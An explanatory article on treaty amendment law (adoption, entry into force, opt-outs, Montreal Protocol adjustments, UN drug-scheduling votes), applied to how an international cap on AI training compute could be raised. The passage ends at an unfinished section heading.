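# How decisions to relax treaty limits take effect: binding votes, opt-outs, ratification and expiry, applied to an AI training halt

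## How a treaty rule is changed: adoption, entry into force and who is bound

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. These states are its parties, and an organisation such as the European Union can also be a party. Treaties often last for decades while the facts behind them change, so most modern ones contain articles on how the parties may change the rules. A change is a *relaxation* if it lets parties do more than before and a *tightening* if it lets them do less.

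Suppose that an international agreement caps the computation used to train any one AI model at 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs), the ceiling in one published proposal for a training halt, and that its parties later want to raise the cap to 10^25. The treaty's own amendment articles determine when the new cap takes effect and which parties it binds. Where those don't cover the question, general international law applies. The new cap could bind every party soon after a vote, or it could bind only the parties that have formally accepted it, some years later, while the rest stay at 10^24. Under some treaties, a single refusal would keep the old cap in place for everyone.

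### The three steps and their default rules

Changing a treaty rule takes three steps, and a treaty can set a different rule for each. *Adoption* is the decision, by vote or by consensus, that fixes the text of the change, such as when delegates agree to write 10^25 as the new limit. *Entry into force* is when the adopted text becomes law between states. *Coverage* is the set of parties that the change then binds. After a conference votes to raise a limit, the change may still be only a text that has not yet become law.

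The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains the fallback rules for all three steps, which apply where a treaty has no amendment procedure of its own. Article 39 lets parties amend a treaty by agreement, using the rules for making a new one. Under Article 9, every state taking part must consent to the text, except at an international conference, where two thirds of the states present and voting are enough. Article 40 requires whoever proposes an amendment to notify all the contracting states, each of which has a right to take part in deciding on the proposal and negotiating the amendment.

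Under Article 24, a change enters into force in the manner and on the date set out in its text. If the text does not specify them, the change enters into force only once every negotiating state has consented to it. States usually consent by ratification, the formal act of accepting an obligation after any approval their own law requires.

Under Article 40(4), an amendment does not by default bind a party that does not join it. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that drafted these articles, deliberately left out any requirement that all parties agree to an amendment. The Commission explained in its commentary that treaties had come to have so many parties that universal agreement was virtually impossible, and that states had taken to bringing amendments into force among the willing. States had done this since at least 1906, when a new Geneva Convention on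 the wounded replaced the 1864 one between the states that ratified it, while the old one stayed in force for the others. Summaries of treaty law, such as the *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* from ITCILO, the International Labour Organization's training centre, often overstate the requirement by stating that amendments need the consent of all parties unless the treaty provides otherwise.

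The drawback is that two sets of rules then apply under one treaty. If parties A and B ratify the change from 10^24 to 10^25 and party C does not, the new limit applies between A and B. The old limit still applies between C and each of the others, because under Article 30(4)(b) of the Vienna Convention two states are governed by the treaty to which both are parties.

This arrangement is untidy but workable when an amendment tightens a limit, because A and B can obey the stricter rule without wronging anyone. When an amendment relaxes a limit, A cannot use its new freedom without breaking its old promise to C, because a training run at 10^25 that is allowed between A and B still exceeds the 10^24 ceiling that applies between A and C. This is an inference from the wording of the convention, and no court has ruled on such a case, but it suggests that under the default rules one holdout could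 keep the old ceiling in force for every party that owes it a duty.

A few holdouts can keep much of a treaty under its old text. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) shows this by treating a treaty as a bundle of promises between pairs of states. Six parties make 15 pairs. One holdout leaves 5 of them under the old text, and two holdouts leave 9. In general, n parties with k holdouts leave n(n−1)/2 − (n−k)(n−k−1)/2 pairs under the old text. For a relaxation, this count understates the effect of holdouts, because with one holdout among six parties, all five of the others still owe that holdout the old limit.

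Under Article 40(5) of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that joins a treaty after an amendment has entered into force is bound by the amended version, unless it expresses a different intention. By the same default, it is also a party to the unamended treaty in relation to any party not bound by the amendment.

Article 41 allows A and B to agree on 10^25 between themselves if the treaty provides for such side agreements. Otherwise, the treaty must not prohibit the agreement, and the agreement must leave the other parties' rights and obligations untouched and must not depart from a provision on which the treaty's purpose depends. The Commission's example of a side agreement that fails is one that changes the substantive provisions of a disarmament treaty. A training limit looks, again by inference, much closer to disarmament than to a convention on road signs, since each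 party would hold back largely because the others do.

### Why numbers and lists go in annexes

Most drafters don't want to repeat this process each time a figure goes out of date, so they usually split the treaty. The main text holds the duties and institutions, and an annex (sometimes called a schedule or an appendix) holds the numbers and lists, often with an easier procedure for changing them. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change put each developed country's emission limit in an annex. CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, lists the species it protects in appendices. Malgosia Fitzmaurice's *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty* (2023) cites an observation by Aurélie Tardieu that fits these cases: the drafters regarded certain elements of the treaty as variables from the outset.

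The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 shows how far apart the two routes can be. To amend its main text, a majority of all parties must vote in favour at a special conference and no party may vote against. The amendment then enters into force for everyone 30 days after all the states that voted for it have ratified. For technical parts of the treaty's protocol and annexes there is a lighter track:

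1. A party sends its proposed change to the head of the treaty organisation, who has up to 60 days to assess the consequences.
2. The organisation's Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, has up to 90 days to make a recommendation.
3. If the Council recommends the change and no party objects within 90 days, the parties have approved it. An objection sends the matter to the full conference of the parties.
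4. The change takes effect for all parties 180 days after the official notice of approval, unless the Council or the conference sets another period.

The lighter track is open only to changes "of an administrative or technical nature", and the Council checks whether a proposal qualifies. That condition would matter for AI. A figure of 10^24 FLOP looks technical, but in a treaty whose main purpose is to cap training it would also be the central obligation, and a party that disliked 10^25 could argue that no technical procedure should touch it. Drafters who want the cap to move easily would need to name it expressly as something the easier route can change. (This too is an inference; the test-ban treaty has no comparable number.)

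Being the treaty's highest body does not in itself entitle the parties' regular meeting to set a new figure. The conference of the parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco convention may take "decisions necessary to promote its effective implementation". In Lukasz Gruszczynski's view, as reported by Fitzmaurice, those words give the conference no power to bind states, whereas the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer expressly grants such a power. Negotiators know that this wording matters. In July 2025 the voting rules for amendments and annexes were still among the open questions in the talks on a plastics treaty, according to The Global Observatory's *How to Design an Effective Plastics Treaty in the Face of Uncertainty* (2025).

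### Four families of amendment procedure

The fullest count of how often states choose each design covers environmental treaties. Bélanger and Morin read 691 of them, each with at least three parties, signed between 1857 and 2015. They found amendment provisions in 335, a little under half. The Vienna rules apply by default to the other 356. Because a treaty may have one procedure for its main text and another for its annexes, the 335 treaties contain 491 procedures, 163 of which deal with annexes alone. Bélanger and Morin coded each procedure on adoption, entry into force and coverage, found 52 combinations, and grouped them into four families.

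A *hard veto* lets any party stop a change for everybody. The 2013 agreement on marine oil pollution in the Arctic gives each party this veto, because all of them must agree to an amendment in writing. The amendment takes effect 120 days after the last party reports that it has finished its domestic procedures.

Under a *soft veto* each party can still block adoption, but a party that fails to ratify an adopted amendment exempts only itself. An amendment to the 2001 treaty on plant genetic resources for food and agriculture requires consensus among the parties present at the treaty's governing body, then ratification by two thirds of the membership, and it binds only the states that ratified it. Bélanger and Morin point out that a government may be tempted to join the consensus to avoid the embarrassment of a veto, knowing that it will never ratify.

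With a *soft majority*, no single party can block adoption, but each can keep the change from applying to itself by withholding acceptance or, in some treaties, by lodging an objection (an opt-out). The United Nations climate convention of 1992 is typical. If the parties cannot reach consensus, three quarters of those present and voting can adopt an amendment. The amendment enters into force after three quarters of all parties have accepted it, and it binds only the parties that have done so.

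The *hard majority* also removes the opt-out. The International Tropical Timber Agreement of 2006 gives 1,000 votes to producing countries as a group and 1,000 to consuming countries. Adopting an amendment takes two thirds of the producers' votes and 60 percent of the consumers', cast by at least half the members of each group. To enter into force, the amendment must then be accepted by two thirds of the members of each group, holding 75 percent of that group's votes. A country that still has not accepted it 90 days after that threshold is met ceases to be a party.

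| Family | Procedures | Median number of parties | Average amendments per treaty | What it would do to a 10^25 limit (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard veto | 166 (33.8%) | 8 | 0.87 | Binds all parties after all have consented; one refusal keeps 10^24 for everyone |
| Soft veto | 100 (20.4%) | 13 | 0.62 | Needs consensus, then binds those that ratify |
| Soft majority | 193 (39.3%) | 38 | 2.75 | Passes over a minority's votes, but does not bind parties that stay out |
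| Hard majority | 30 (6.1%) | 30 | 1.40 | Binds every party that remains in the treaty |

(The counts add up to 489. Bélanger and Morin left two procedures unclassified because their wording on adoption was unclear.)

The timber agreement roughly preserves consent, since a country that rejects the change leaves the treaty and has no obligations under it. Only 16 of the 491 procedures can bind a country that rejects a change but stays in the treaty, and most of those are narrow. Under the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, an amendment can bind a state that never accepted it, but each of the nuclear-armed original parties has a veto. An amendment to the International Plant Protection Convention binds every party after two thirds have ratified it, but only if it creates no new obligations. A few treaties go further. The African nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty requires only a simple majority,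 and the Abidjan Convention on the West and Central African coast does not require ratification. When Bélanger and Morin wrote, the parties had never amended either treaty, so these clauses offer almost no evidence of how a state behaves when a vote binds it against its will on something important.

### What the survey's correlations can support

Parties had amended treaties with explicit amendment procedures 1.42 times on average, and treaties without them 0.10 times. Workable procedures and frequent amendment go together, but the gap does not establish that the procedures cause more amendments. Drafters who expect a treaty to need updating are the most likely to include a procedure, and treaties with many parties, where informal renegotiation is hard, have one more often. Ease of amendment also doesn't fully explain the differences among the four families of procedures. A soft veto is easier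 to satisfy than a hard one, yet treaties with soft vetoes have the fewest amendments. The high figure for soft majorities is probably due partly to annexes, because 45 percent of the procedures in that family apply only to annexes, and parties often revisit lists.

Amendment procedures also vary with how unequal the parties are in power. Bélanger and Morin measure this inequality as the richest party's share of the parties' combined GDP minus the share it would have if all were equal. If the richest of eight parties has half the total, the measure is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. The median is 0.30 for treaties without amendment procedures and 0.23 for treaties with them. Of the four families, hard-veto treaties have the most unequal membership. Their upper quartile is 0.51, while no other family's exceeds 0.30. The United States and Russia appear disproportionately in hard-veto treaties. China tends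 to be in soft-majority treaties, partly because it has signed fewer environmental treaties and those it has signed are mostly large.

Bélanger and Morin's explanation, which they present as a hypothesis for others to test, is that strong states do not like to give up bargaining power for a vote they might lose. Size is an obvious rival explanation, since hard-veto treaties also have the fewest members, and unanimity is workable among eight governments but not among eighty. If environmental practice is any guide, both explanations lead to the same expectation for AI. An agreement among the few states able to carry out the largest training runs would be small and unequal, so its strongest members would probably insist on a veto over any change to the cap.

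### Which way the change runs

The survey records how parties may change a rule but not whether a change loosened or tightened it, so none of these averages shows how relaxations have fared. The article's discussion mostly assumes that changes tighten the rules, and it describes reluctant states trying to evade new obligations. Its leading example is the Stockholm Convention on long-lasting toxic chemicals, whose parties had added 20 substances to the original 12. Australia had accepted none of the additions, India eight and China eleven.

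Whether a change relaxes or tightens a treaty rule depends on its legal effect, not on whether a number goes up or down. Raising a ceiling on training relaxes the rule, while raising a minimum standard for data-centre security tightens it. Similarly, a new entry tightens the rule if it goes on a list of banned chemicals and relaxes it if it goes on a list of exemptions. One package can do both, for instance by raising the cap to 10^25 and requiring more inspections in return, in which case each provision must be classified separately.

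The same clause can also have different effects depending on whether parties are tightening a rule or relaxing it. A state that opts out of a tighter rule keeps its old freedom, which is normally what it wanted. But opting out of a relaxed rule only keeps the state itself restricted, when its real worry is what the others will now do. The plant protection convention's proviso on new obligations also depends on the direction of the change. An amendment that only lifts a restriction arguably creates no new obligation for anyone, so two thirds of the parties might be able to loosen a limit for everyone but not tighten it for a party that objects. A cautious state negotiating a limit on AI training would have reason to examine such wording closely, because a proviso that appears to protect all dissenters would protect only those who want to train more.

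## Binding adjustments: the Montreal Protocol

Under *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the parties' annual meeting can change the limits on a listed chemical by a decision called an adjustment, which binds every party without ratification or any right to object. The Protocol has no proviso like the one in the plant protection convention. It first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, then widely used in refrigerators and spray cans) and halons (fire-extinguishing agents), and it now has 198 parties. They have made adjustments since 1990, nearly always to tighten a limit. The record is therefore good evidence on how fast a binding decision can take effect and whom it covers, but much weaker evidence on how states behave when one loosens a limit.

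### Article 2(9), step by step

Article 2(9) of the Protocol sets out the procedure. The *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), published by the treaty's administrative office, the Ozone Secretariat, contains the text as it stood after the first changes.

1. Expert panels assess the science, technology and economics of the existing controls. The parties must base any adjustment on these assessments.
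2. The Secretariat sends a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus.
4. If those efforts fail, the parties may vote "as a last resort". The proposal needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the other parties.
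5. The depositary, the UN Secretary-General, notifies all parties of the decision.
6. Six months after the depositary circulates that notice, the adjustment enters into force for every party, unless the decision itself sets another date.

The "developing countries" here are those whose consumption per head was low at the outset. Article 5 gives them later deadlines, so ozone negotiators call them Article 5 parties.

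An adjustment normally takes at least a year from proposal to entry into force, because it requires six months' notice before the meeting and a six-month wait after it. The parties adopted one set of adjustments in Copenhagen in late November 1992, and it became binding on all of them ten months later, on 22 September 1993. By contrast, only 65 parties had ratified the London Amendment by the end of July 1993, three years after its adoption. Ratification is still slow; in November 2026, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that 176 of 198 parties had ratified the 2016 Kigali Amendment.

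When an adjustment relaxes a limit, the old limit ends for all parties on the same day, which avoids the holdout problem of the default rules. Article 2(11) lets any party apply stricter measures than the Protocol requires. A party that disliked a higher limit could therefore keep the lower one at home, but it could no longer hold the others to it.

### From a share of consumption to a double majority

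Under the 1987 text, an adjustment needed the support of two thirds of the parties present and voting, and those in favour had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. A few large consumers with more than half of the total could therefore block any change. *The London Amendment (1990)* (Ozone Secretariat, 1990) replaced the consumption requirement with the two separate majorities of the present rule.

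Suppose that 150 parties vote, of which 110 are developing countries and 40 are not. The two-thirds threshold is 100 votes. The 110 developing countries could reach it alone, but an adjustment also needs a majority of the other 40, which is 21 votes. Twenty developed countries, or 13 percent of the parties voting, can thus block an adjustment. With these numbers, the double majority mainly protects the smaller group. The developing countries get less from their separate majority, because 51 votes against already defeat a proposal under the two-thirds rule.

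Comparing the two texts suggests that the old rule would also have shifted power over time. Developing countries could delay their cuts by ten years, so developed countries that cut on schedule would have held a shrinking share of the remaining consumption, and therefore of the votes. The double majority does not depend on consumption. A training treaty that weighted votes by computing power would have a related flaw, since the states best placed to use a higher cap would have the most say in adopting it. Requiring separate majorities, for instance of states that host the largest AI developers and states that do not, would let either group stop a change. These two points about a training treaty are also inferences.

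The new voting rule was part of a larger bargain in the London Amendment, which also set up a fund to pay developing countries' agreed extra costs of compliance. A developing country that cannot comply because the money or technology has not arrived may notify the Secretariat, and the other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until their meeting has considered the case. These protections probably made it easier for developing countries to accept the risk of losing a vote. The fund is still running, and the Ozone Secretariat reported that the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029 at their meeting in Kigali in November 2026.

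### Changing a limit and changing the list

An adjustment can change the amount and timing of the limits on a substance already listed under the Protocol. It can also change the substance's ozone-depleting potential, the factor that converts tonnes into a common measure of damage. Under Article 2(10), adding a substance to the lists or removing one instead requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. The parties therefore needed amendments to control methyl bromide, a pesticide, and the two families of chemicals that replaced CFCs: first hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and later hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none but warm the climate.

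The boundary was less clear in 1987, when a sentence in the original Article 2(10) made a decision on listing a chemical effective once two thirds of the parties present and voting had accepted it. The London Amendment deleted that sentence. States were willing to accept majority decisions on how fast to cut a chemical, but apparently not on which chemicals to cut.

An adjustment could therefore relax the limit on a chemical, but ending control of it altogether would take a ratified amendment. This suggests that a training treaty on the same model could raise its cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP by adjustment but could not abolish the cap that way. Adjustments are also "binding on all Parties" only in a qualified sense, because a state that has not ratified the amendment listing a substance has no limit on that substance to adjust.

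### The adjustments since 1990

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings.

| Meeting | Main changes | Loosening |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Faster cuts in the original CFCs and halons | None evident |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | For developed countries, zero halons from 1994 and zero CFCs from 1996; the end date for carbon tetrachloride moved from 2000 to 1996, and for methyl chloroform from 2005 to 1996 | New exemptions for essential uses, alongside the earlier dates |
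| Vienna, 1995 | A lower HCFC cap and a 2010 end date for methyl bromide in developed countries; an HCFC end date of 2040 for developing countries | None evident |
| Montreal, 1997 | The methyl bromide date moved from 2010 to 2005 for developed countries, with a new date of 2015 for developing ones | A wider methyl bromide exemption; a new basis for developing countries' production limits |
| Beijing, 1999 | An end to the extra production that parties could make to supply developing countries, by 2010 for CFCs and halons and by 2015 for methyl bromide | None evident |
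| Montreal, 2007 | Developing countries' HCFC end date moved from 2040 to 2030, with a small allowance for servicing equipment until 2040 | None evident |
| Quito, 2018 | More permitted uses for the last HCFC allowance | Yes |

None of these adjustments went to a vote. In July 2026 the parties disagreed over seats on a committee, and Megumi Seki, the head of the Ozone Secretariat, hoped they could avoid a vote. It would have been the first under the Protocol, according to the *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on environmental talks. The parties then filled the seats by acclamation. The double majority has therefore never overridden any party, and how an outvoted party would respond is unknown. The possibility of a vote may still have pushed reluctant states towards agreement, but that effect can't be separated from ordinary bargaining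 because every decision was made by consensus.

The 2018 adjustment, adopted in Quito, is the clearest case of loosening. From 2020 to 2030, developed countries may consume HCFCs at up to 0.5 percent of their baseline. The parties had earlier reserved this allowance for servicing existing refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment. In Quito they kept the allowance the same size but extended it to servicing existing fire-protection equipment and to a few specialised uses, such as solvents in rocket-engine manufacture.

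One of the 1997 changes also loosened a duty for some states, at least as worded. Until then, a developing country's limits on both consumption and production of CFCs were based on its past consumption. The 1997 adjustment based the production limit on past production instead (Ozone Secretariat, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, which also contains the 1997 and 1999 texts). If a country had consumed 1,000 tonnes a year and produced 1,500, both below the Protocol's ceiling per head of population, its production baseline would have risen from 1,000 to 1,500 tonnes. The change lowered the baseline for countries that produced less than they consumed.

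Some figures look like relaxations but leave the real limit unchanged. The adjusted CFC schedule at one point allowed 150 percent of 1986 levels, but over 18 months, which is the same annual rate as before. In 1995 the parties lowered methyl bromide's ozone-depleting potential from 0.7 to 0.6, so each tonne counted for less. Because the limits on methyl bromide were percentages of each party's own past level, measured in the same units, the baseline shrank by the same proportion and nobody gained any tonnes. A training limit in absolute FLOP would not adjust in this way. If the parties decided to count low-precision arithmetic at half weight, they would raise the real limit without changing the 10^24 figure. A training treaty should therefore make its counting rules as hard to change as the cap itself (again an inference).

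The parties made no adjustment in 2025, and the Ozone Secretariat reported none among the main outcomes of the November 2026 meeting, which adopted 22 decisions. In July 2025 the parties reviewed developing countries' HCFC allowance for servicing equipment from 2030 to 2040, which averages 2.5 percent of baseline a year. They kept it and saw no need for a formal decision, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Pressure to tighten limits continues. *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, by the campaign group Environmental Investigation Agency, reports that the November 2025 meeting asked for information on a faster reduction in HFCs as part of a funding study.

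Azerbaijan recently asked for a looser duty without using the adjustment procedure. The Kigali Amendment, which entered into force for Azerbaijan only in February 2026, gives a few countries a gentler HFC schedule in the early years, and Azerbaijan asked to join them. Its proposed text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Draft decisions for consideration by the Thirty-Eighth Meeting of the Parties* (2026), would simply "confirm" that the gentler schedule applies. Canada, the United States and the EU were open to discussing the request but wanted the reasons and data behind it.

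### What "adjustments and reductions" permits

Under Article 2(9), the parties may decide whether to make "further adjustments and reductions" of production or consumption, and set their scope, amount and timing. The natural reading is that an adjustment can raise a limit as well as lower it, although the wording does not expressly allow an increase. If every adjustment had to lower a limit, the word "reductions" would have been enough.

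Some of the treaty's wording supports a narrower reading, under which adjustments can only tighten limits. "Further" suggests more changes of the same kind, and the 1987 text referred to adjustments and reductions "from 1986 levels", which implies movement down from a starting point. The preamble names the elimination of ozone-depleting substances as the ultimate objective. The London Amendment removed the reference to 1986, probably because it set 1989 as the baseline for the substances it added. That deletion removed one of the better textual arguments for the narrower reading.

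Practice favours the broader reading, though only for small changes. In 1997 and 2018 the parties used Article 2(9), by consensus, to let at least some states do more than before. They have not used it to delay a phase-out date or to raise a main limit for everyone. A proposal to do so would have to rest on the expert assessments, and a party that opposed it could argue that the assessments did not support the change. Article 2(9) sets no maximum size for an adjustment. The drafters of a training limit could avoid the dispute over interpretation by writing that the parties may "raise or lower" the limit.

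### Exemptions as the usual route

Parties that still need a banned substance usually seek an exemption instead of an adjustment. Most of the Protocol's zero limits apply "save to the extent that the Parties decide to permit" production or consumption for uses they agree are essential or, for methyl bromide, critical. An exemption leaves the schedule unchanged and allows a party a stated quantity for stated uses, usually for a year or two. The zero limit then applies again unless the parties grant another exemption. Exemptions also take effect without the six-month wait that follows an adjustment.

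Methyl bromide was the largest test. Farmers injected it into the soil before planting several crops, and comparable substitutes were scarce. Under the 1997 adjustment, developed countries had to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for critical uses. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, describes how the United States obtained its exemption.

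The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited users to apply for exemptions in May 2002, and its biologists and economists reviewed the applications. In February 2003 the United States asked the parties for about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses. Two expert bodies under the Protocol evaluated each country's request and made recommendations. The parties deadlocked over the exemptions in November 2003 and called the Protocol's first extraordinary meeting. At that meeting, in March 2004, they agreed on 8,942 tonnes for the United States in 2005. Of this, 7,659 tonnes could be new production and consumption, and the remaining 1,283 had to come from existing stocks.

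The exemption of 7,659 tonnes was large by the Protocol's standards. In 2003 and 2004 the schedule had limited developed countries to 30 percent of their 1991 level, and the exemption was also 30 percent of the US level in 1991, which was about 25,500 tonnes. The United States in effect kept its 2004 ceiling for another year instead of falling to zero, although the official schedule had not changed.

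The parties required users to take every technically and economically feasible step to reduce their need, and allowed new production only where existing stocks could not supply enough. Judging whether stocks were sufficient depended on information that the United States controlled. EPA declined to publish the size of the national stockpile, and the court noted that the record suggested it was at least as large as the whole 2005 exemption. An expert for the Natural Resources Defense Council, the environmental group that sued, estimated that the new production would cause more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers. That estimate came from one side in a lawsuit, and the figures are small for a large population, but ozone loss from an exemption also affects countries that did not receive it.

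The deadlock shows that opponents can delay a relaxation when parties seek consensus and nobody forces a vote. The approaching deadline gave both sides a reason to settle. Without a decision, the limit would have fallen to zero in January 2005, so the parties that wanted more methyl bromide had to secure an agreement.

Aviation may lead to another exemption. Developed countries stopped producing halons in 1994, but aircraft still rely on recycled halon 1301 to put out fires in engines and cargo holds. At the July 2026 talks, the Protocol's fire-suppression experts projected that supplies would run out around 2035, give or take four years, but aircraft designs now in production will need the chemical for at least 50 years. India asked for a simpler procedure for essential-use requests.

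A training treaty could copy this route by keeping a general cap of 10^24 FLOP and letting the parties approve single training runs above it, each with a stated purpose, size and set of safeguards. That would be a much smaller step than raising the cap for everyone. But it would share the weakness of the methyl bromide system, because the applicant would know far more than the other parties about whether it needed the run. A finished model also doesn't expire at the end of the year. (These are inferences from the ozone case.)

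### Whether the parties consented in advance

The usual objection to a binding vote is that a state should not have to accept an obligation it rejected. Supporters of adjustments can answer that each party accepted Article 2(9) when it joined, so every later adjustment rests on that original consent. The limits on the power strengthen this answer, because a party knew from the start which substances an adjustment could affect, that it would get six months' notice, and that the decision had to follow an expert assessment.

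States that ratify consent only to a method of deciding, before anyone knows what the decisions will be. A state that ratified the London Amendment in 1991 accepted a 2005 phase-out date for methyl chloroform, and the following year the parties moved the date to 1996. Some parties had not even accepted the current voting rule, a double majority introduced by the London Amendment. That amendment entered into force in August 1992 for the states that had ratified it, so when the parties met in Copenhagen that November, some were presumably under the new rule and others under the old one. The meeting reached consensus, so it never had to decide which rule to apply.

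The argument that states consented in advance is even weaker for a relaxation. They joined a treaty that aims at elimination, so they could expect adjustments to lower the limits. A party that had closed its factories on that understanding could fairly complain if a majority then let others reopen theirs.

National legislatures may also limit the consent their governments give. When the US Congress wrote the Protocol into domestic law, it counted adjustments as part of the treaty, but in 1998 it tied the methyl bromide phase-out to the schedule as it stood that October.

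Every adjustment to the Protocol so far has had the parties' agreement at the time, so none has relied on their advance consent alone. An AI training limit would depend more on advance consent. A government that stopped its own large training runs because its rivals had stopped theirs would be accepting, years in advance, that a vote could release those rivals from the limit.

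## Binding votes on drug schedules and chemical weapons lists

Governments sometimes lose votes on binding changes under the United Nations drug treaties, which has not yet happened to any party over an adjustment to the Montreal Protocol. In December 2020, 25 states opposed loosening a control on cannabis and were outvoted.

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 has four schedules, which determine how strictly the parties must control each drug. The Commission on Narcotic Drugs can change the schedules by vote. The UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) elects the Commission's 53 members, but the convention has more than 180 parties, so most of the states that a vote binds take no part in it.

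### How a schedule changes

Article 3 of the convention sets out the procedure. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) quotes most of it in *Commission v Hungary* (2026).

1. A party or the World Health Organization (WHO) tells the UN Secretary-General that a schedule may need changing.
2. WHO's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence reviews the evidence on harm, dependence and medical use, and WHO makes a recommendation.
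3. The Commission votes. A simple majority of the members present and voting is enough, and abstentions do not count.
4. The Secretary-General notifies the parties, and the change takes effect for each party on the day it receives the notice.
5. Any party then has 90 days to ask ECOSOC for a review. ECOSOC can confirm, alter or reverse the change, and its decision is final. Until it decides, the change stays in effect.

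The last two steps matter most when a change loosens a control. A Montreal adjustment normally takes effect after six months, but a looser drug schedule applies at once and stays in force during any review. If a training treaty copied this rule, a developer could start a run above the old cap, and perhaps finish it, before the reviewing body decided (an inference).

### The cannabis vote of December 2020

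WHO sent the Commission six recommendations on cannabis in January 2019. The Commission postponed the vote in March 2020, held three more debates, and voted on 2 December. It rejected five and accepted one, which removed cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV. The vote on that recommendation was 27 to 25 with one abstention (Commission on Narcotic Drugs, *Deletion of cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV*, 2020). If one supporter had switched sides, the vote would have tied at 26–26 and the proposal would have failed.

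Cannabis had been in Schedule IV for 59 years, alongside heroin, according to UN News' *UN commission reclassifies cannabis, yet still considered harmful*. In the 1961 convention, Schedule IV adds two duties to the full controls of Schedule I. Parties must take any special measures they think the drug's dangers require, and they must ban the drug, except for small amounts for research, if they consider a ban the best way to protect public health. The vote ended both duties for cannabis.

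Cannabis stayed in Schedule I, so parties must still limit it to medical and scientific use. Canada and Uruguay, which both voted for the change, had already legalised non-medical sales, and the change did not authorise those sales. The EU said in its common position on the vote that the recommendation implied no change in the level of international control. That slightly understates the effect, because two duties did end, but each had applied only as far as a party itself thought necessary. The vote is good evidence that a bare majority can loosen a rule for every party, but the change was too small to give more than weak evidence of what happens when a rule is loosened a lot.

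States also disagreed about whether one of the rejected proposals was a relaxation. WHO had recommended deleting the words "extracts and tinctures" from Schedule I, and the EU held that this would not change the level of control. Hungary argued that it would loosen control of extracts without THC, the main intoxicant in cannabis. A treaty with different voting rules for relaxations and tightenings would need someone to settle such disputes before the vote.

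### How the dissenting states responded

None of the 25 opposing states could opt out, because the 1961 convention gives them no right to do so. They mostly responded with statements. Japan warned of harm to young people and Chile of links to depression and psychosis, according to *UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs deschedules cannabis*, an article on the pro-legalisation news site Global Ganja Report. Hungary told the Commission that the WHO recommendations would increase cannabis use and interfere with national policies. The claim about national policies is hard to reconcile with the text, since the change did not require any state to permit anything.

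Hungary's vote also led to a lawsuit inside the EU. The EU is only an observer at the Commission, but 12 of its members had seats. Over Hungary's opposition, the Council of the EU had adopted by qualified majority a common position that all 12 had to follow. The other 11 did, and they cast 11 of the 27 votes in favour of the proposal. If one of those 11 had also voted against it, the proposal would have failed.

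The European Commission sued Hungary in 2023. In January 2026 the court ruled that Hungary had broken EU law, in part because changes to the UN schedules can directly alter EU criminal law on drugs (court press release, *Failure of a Member State to fulfil obligations*, 2026). The ruling did not change the vote count in Vienna. On 3 December 2026 Hungary disavowed its former government's votes, according to Drug War Chronicle's *UN Drug Policy Meetings Bring Reform Signals and Disputes* (2026).

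So a rule for more than 180 parties depended on whether a bloc of 12 voted together. This suggests that the same could happen in a training treaty. If allied states agreed on a joint vote beforehand, they might in effect decide the outcome in a smaller meeting with its own voting rule.

### Coca leaf: a relaxation that never reached a vote

The Commission can amend a schedule only "in accordance with the recommendation" of WHO. In practice it can accept or refuse WHO's proposal, and if WHO proposes no change, the Commission has nothing to vote on.

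This point decided the latest dispute, which was over coca leaf. The leaves typically contain 0.2 to 0.8 percent cocaine, and people in the Andes have chewed them or drunk them as tea for thousands of years. Both the leaf and cocaine are in Schedule I. In June 2023 Bolivia asked for a review of the leaf's status, and Colombia backed the request a year later, according to *The World Health Organization coca review* (2026) by Martin Jelsma of the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy group.

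WHO's expert committee met in October 2025 and recommended no change for coca leaf. WHO (2026) accepts that traditional chewing and tea do not appear to pose significant public health risks. The committee was concerned that people can easily and profitably turn the leaf into cocaine, while the cocaine market is growing fast. WOLA, an advocacy group that works on Latin America, objects that the four teams of academics WHO hired for the review found no evidence that the leaf is harmful. WOLA's objection concerns harm from the leaf itself, but the convention also covers substances that people can convert into a listed drug.

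At the Commission's session in March 2026, the chair announced that no scheduling action was foreseen. WHO later wrote that the Commission had "confirmed" the outcome, but the members had never voted on it. Supporters of a relaxation therefore lost without learning how many states agreed with them. A training treaty that required a technical panel's recommendation before any increase in the cap would presumably give that panel the same power to stop a relaxation without a vote. Such a rule would guard against a rash majority but give governments a strong reason to fight over who sits on the panel.

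Proposals to tighten controls meet far less resistance. At the same session the Commission placed two synthetic opioids under the 1961 convention, one by 48 votes to none with one abstention and the other by 49 to none, according to the United Nations transcript. Both were potent drugs with no recognised medical use, which made them easier cases than cannabis. The Commission's other business has become more contentious. Every resolution in 2025 and 2026 went to a vote, according to *Progress amidst uncertainty* (2026), a report by the International Drug Policy Consortium, a network of advocacy groups. Resolutions do not change the schedules, but these votes show that the Commission's habit of seeking consensus is not permanent.

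### The 1971 convention's partial right to refuse

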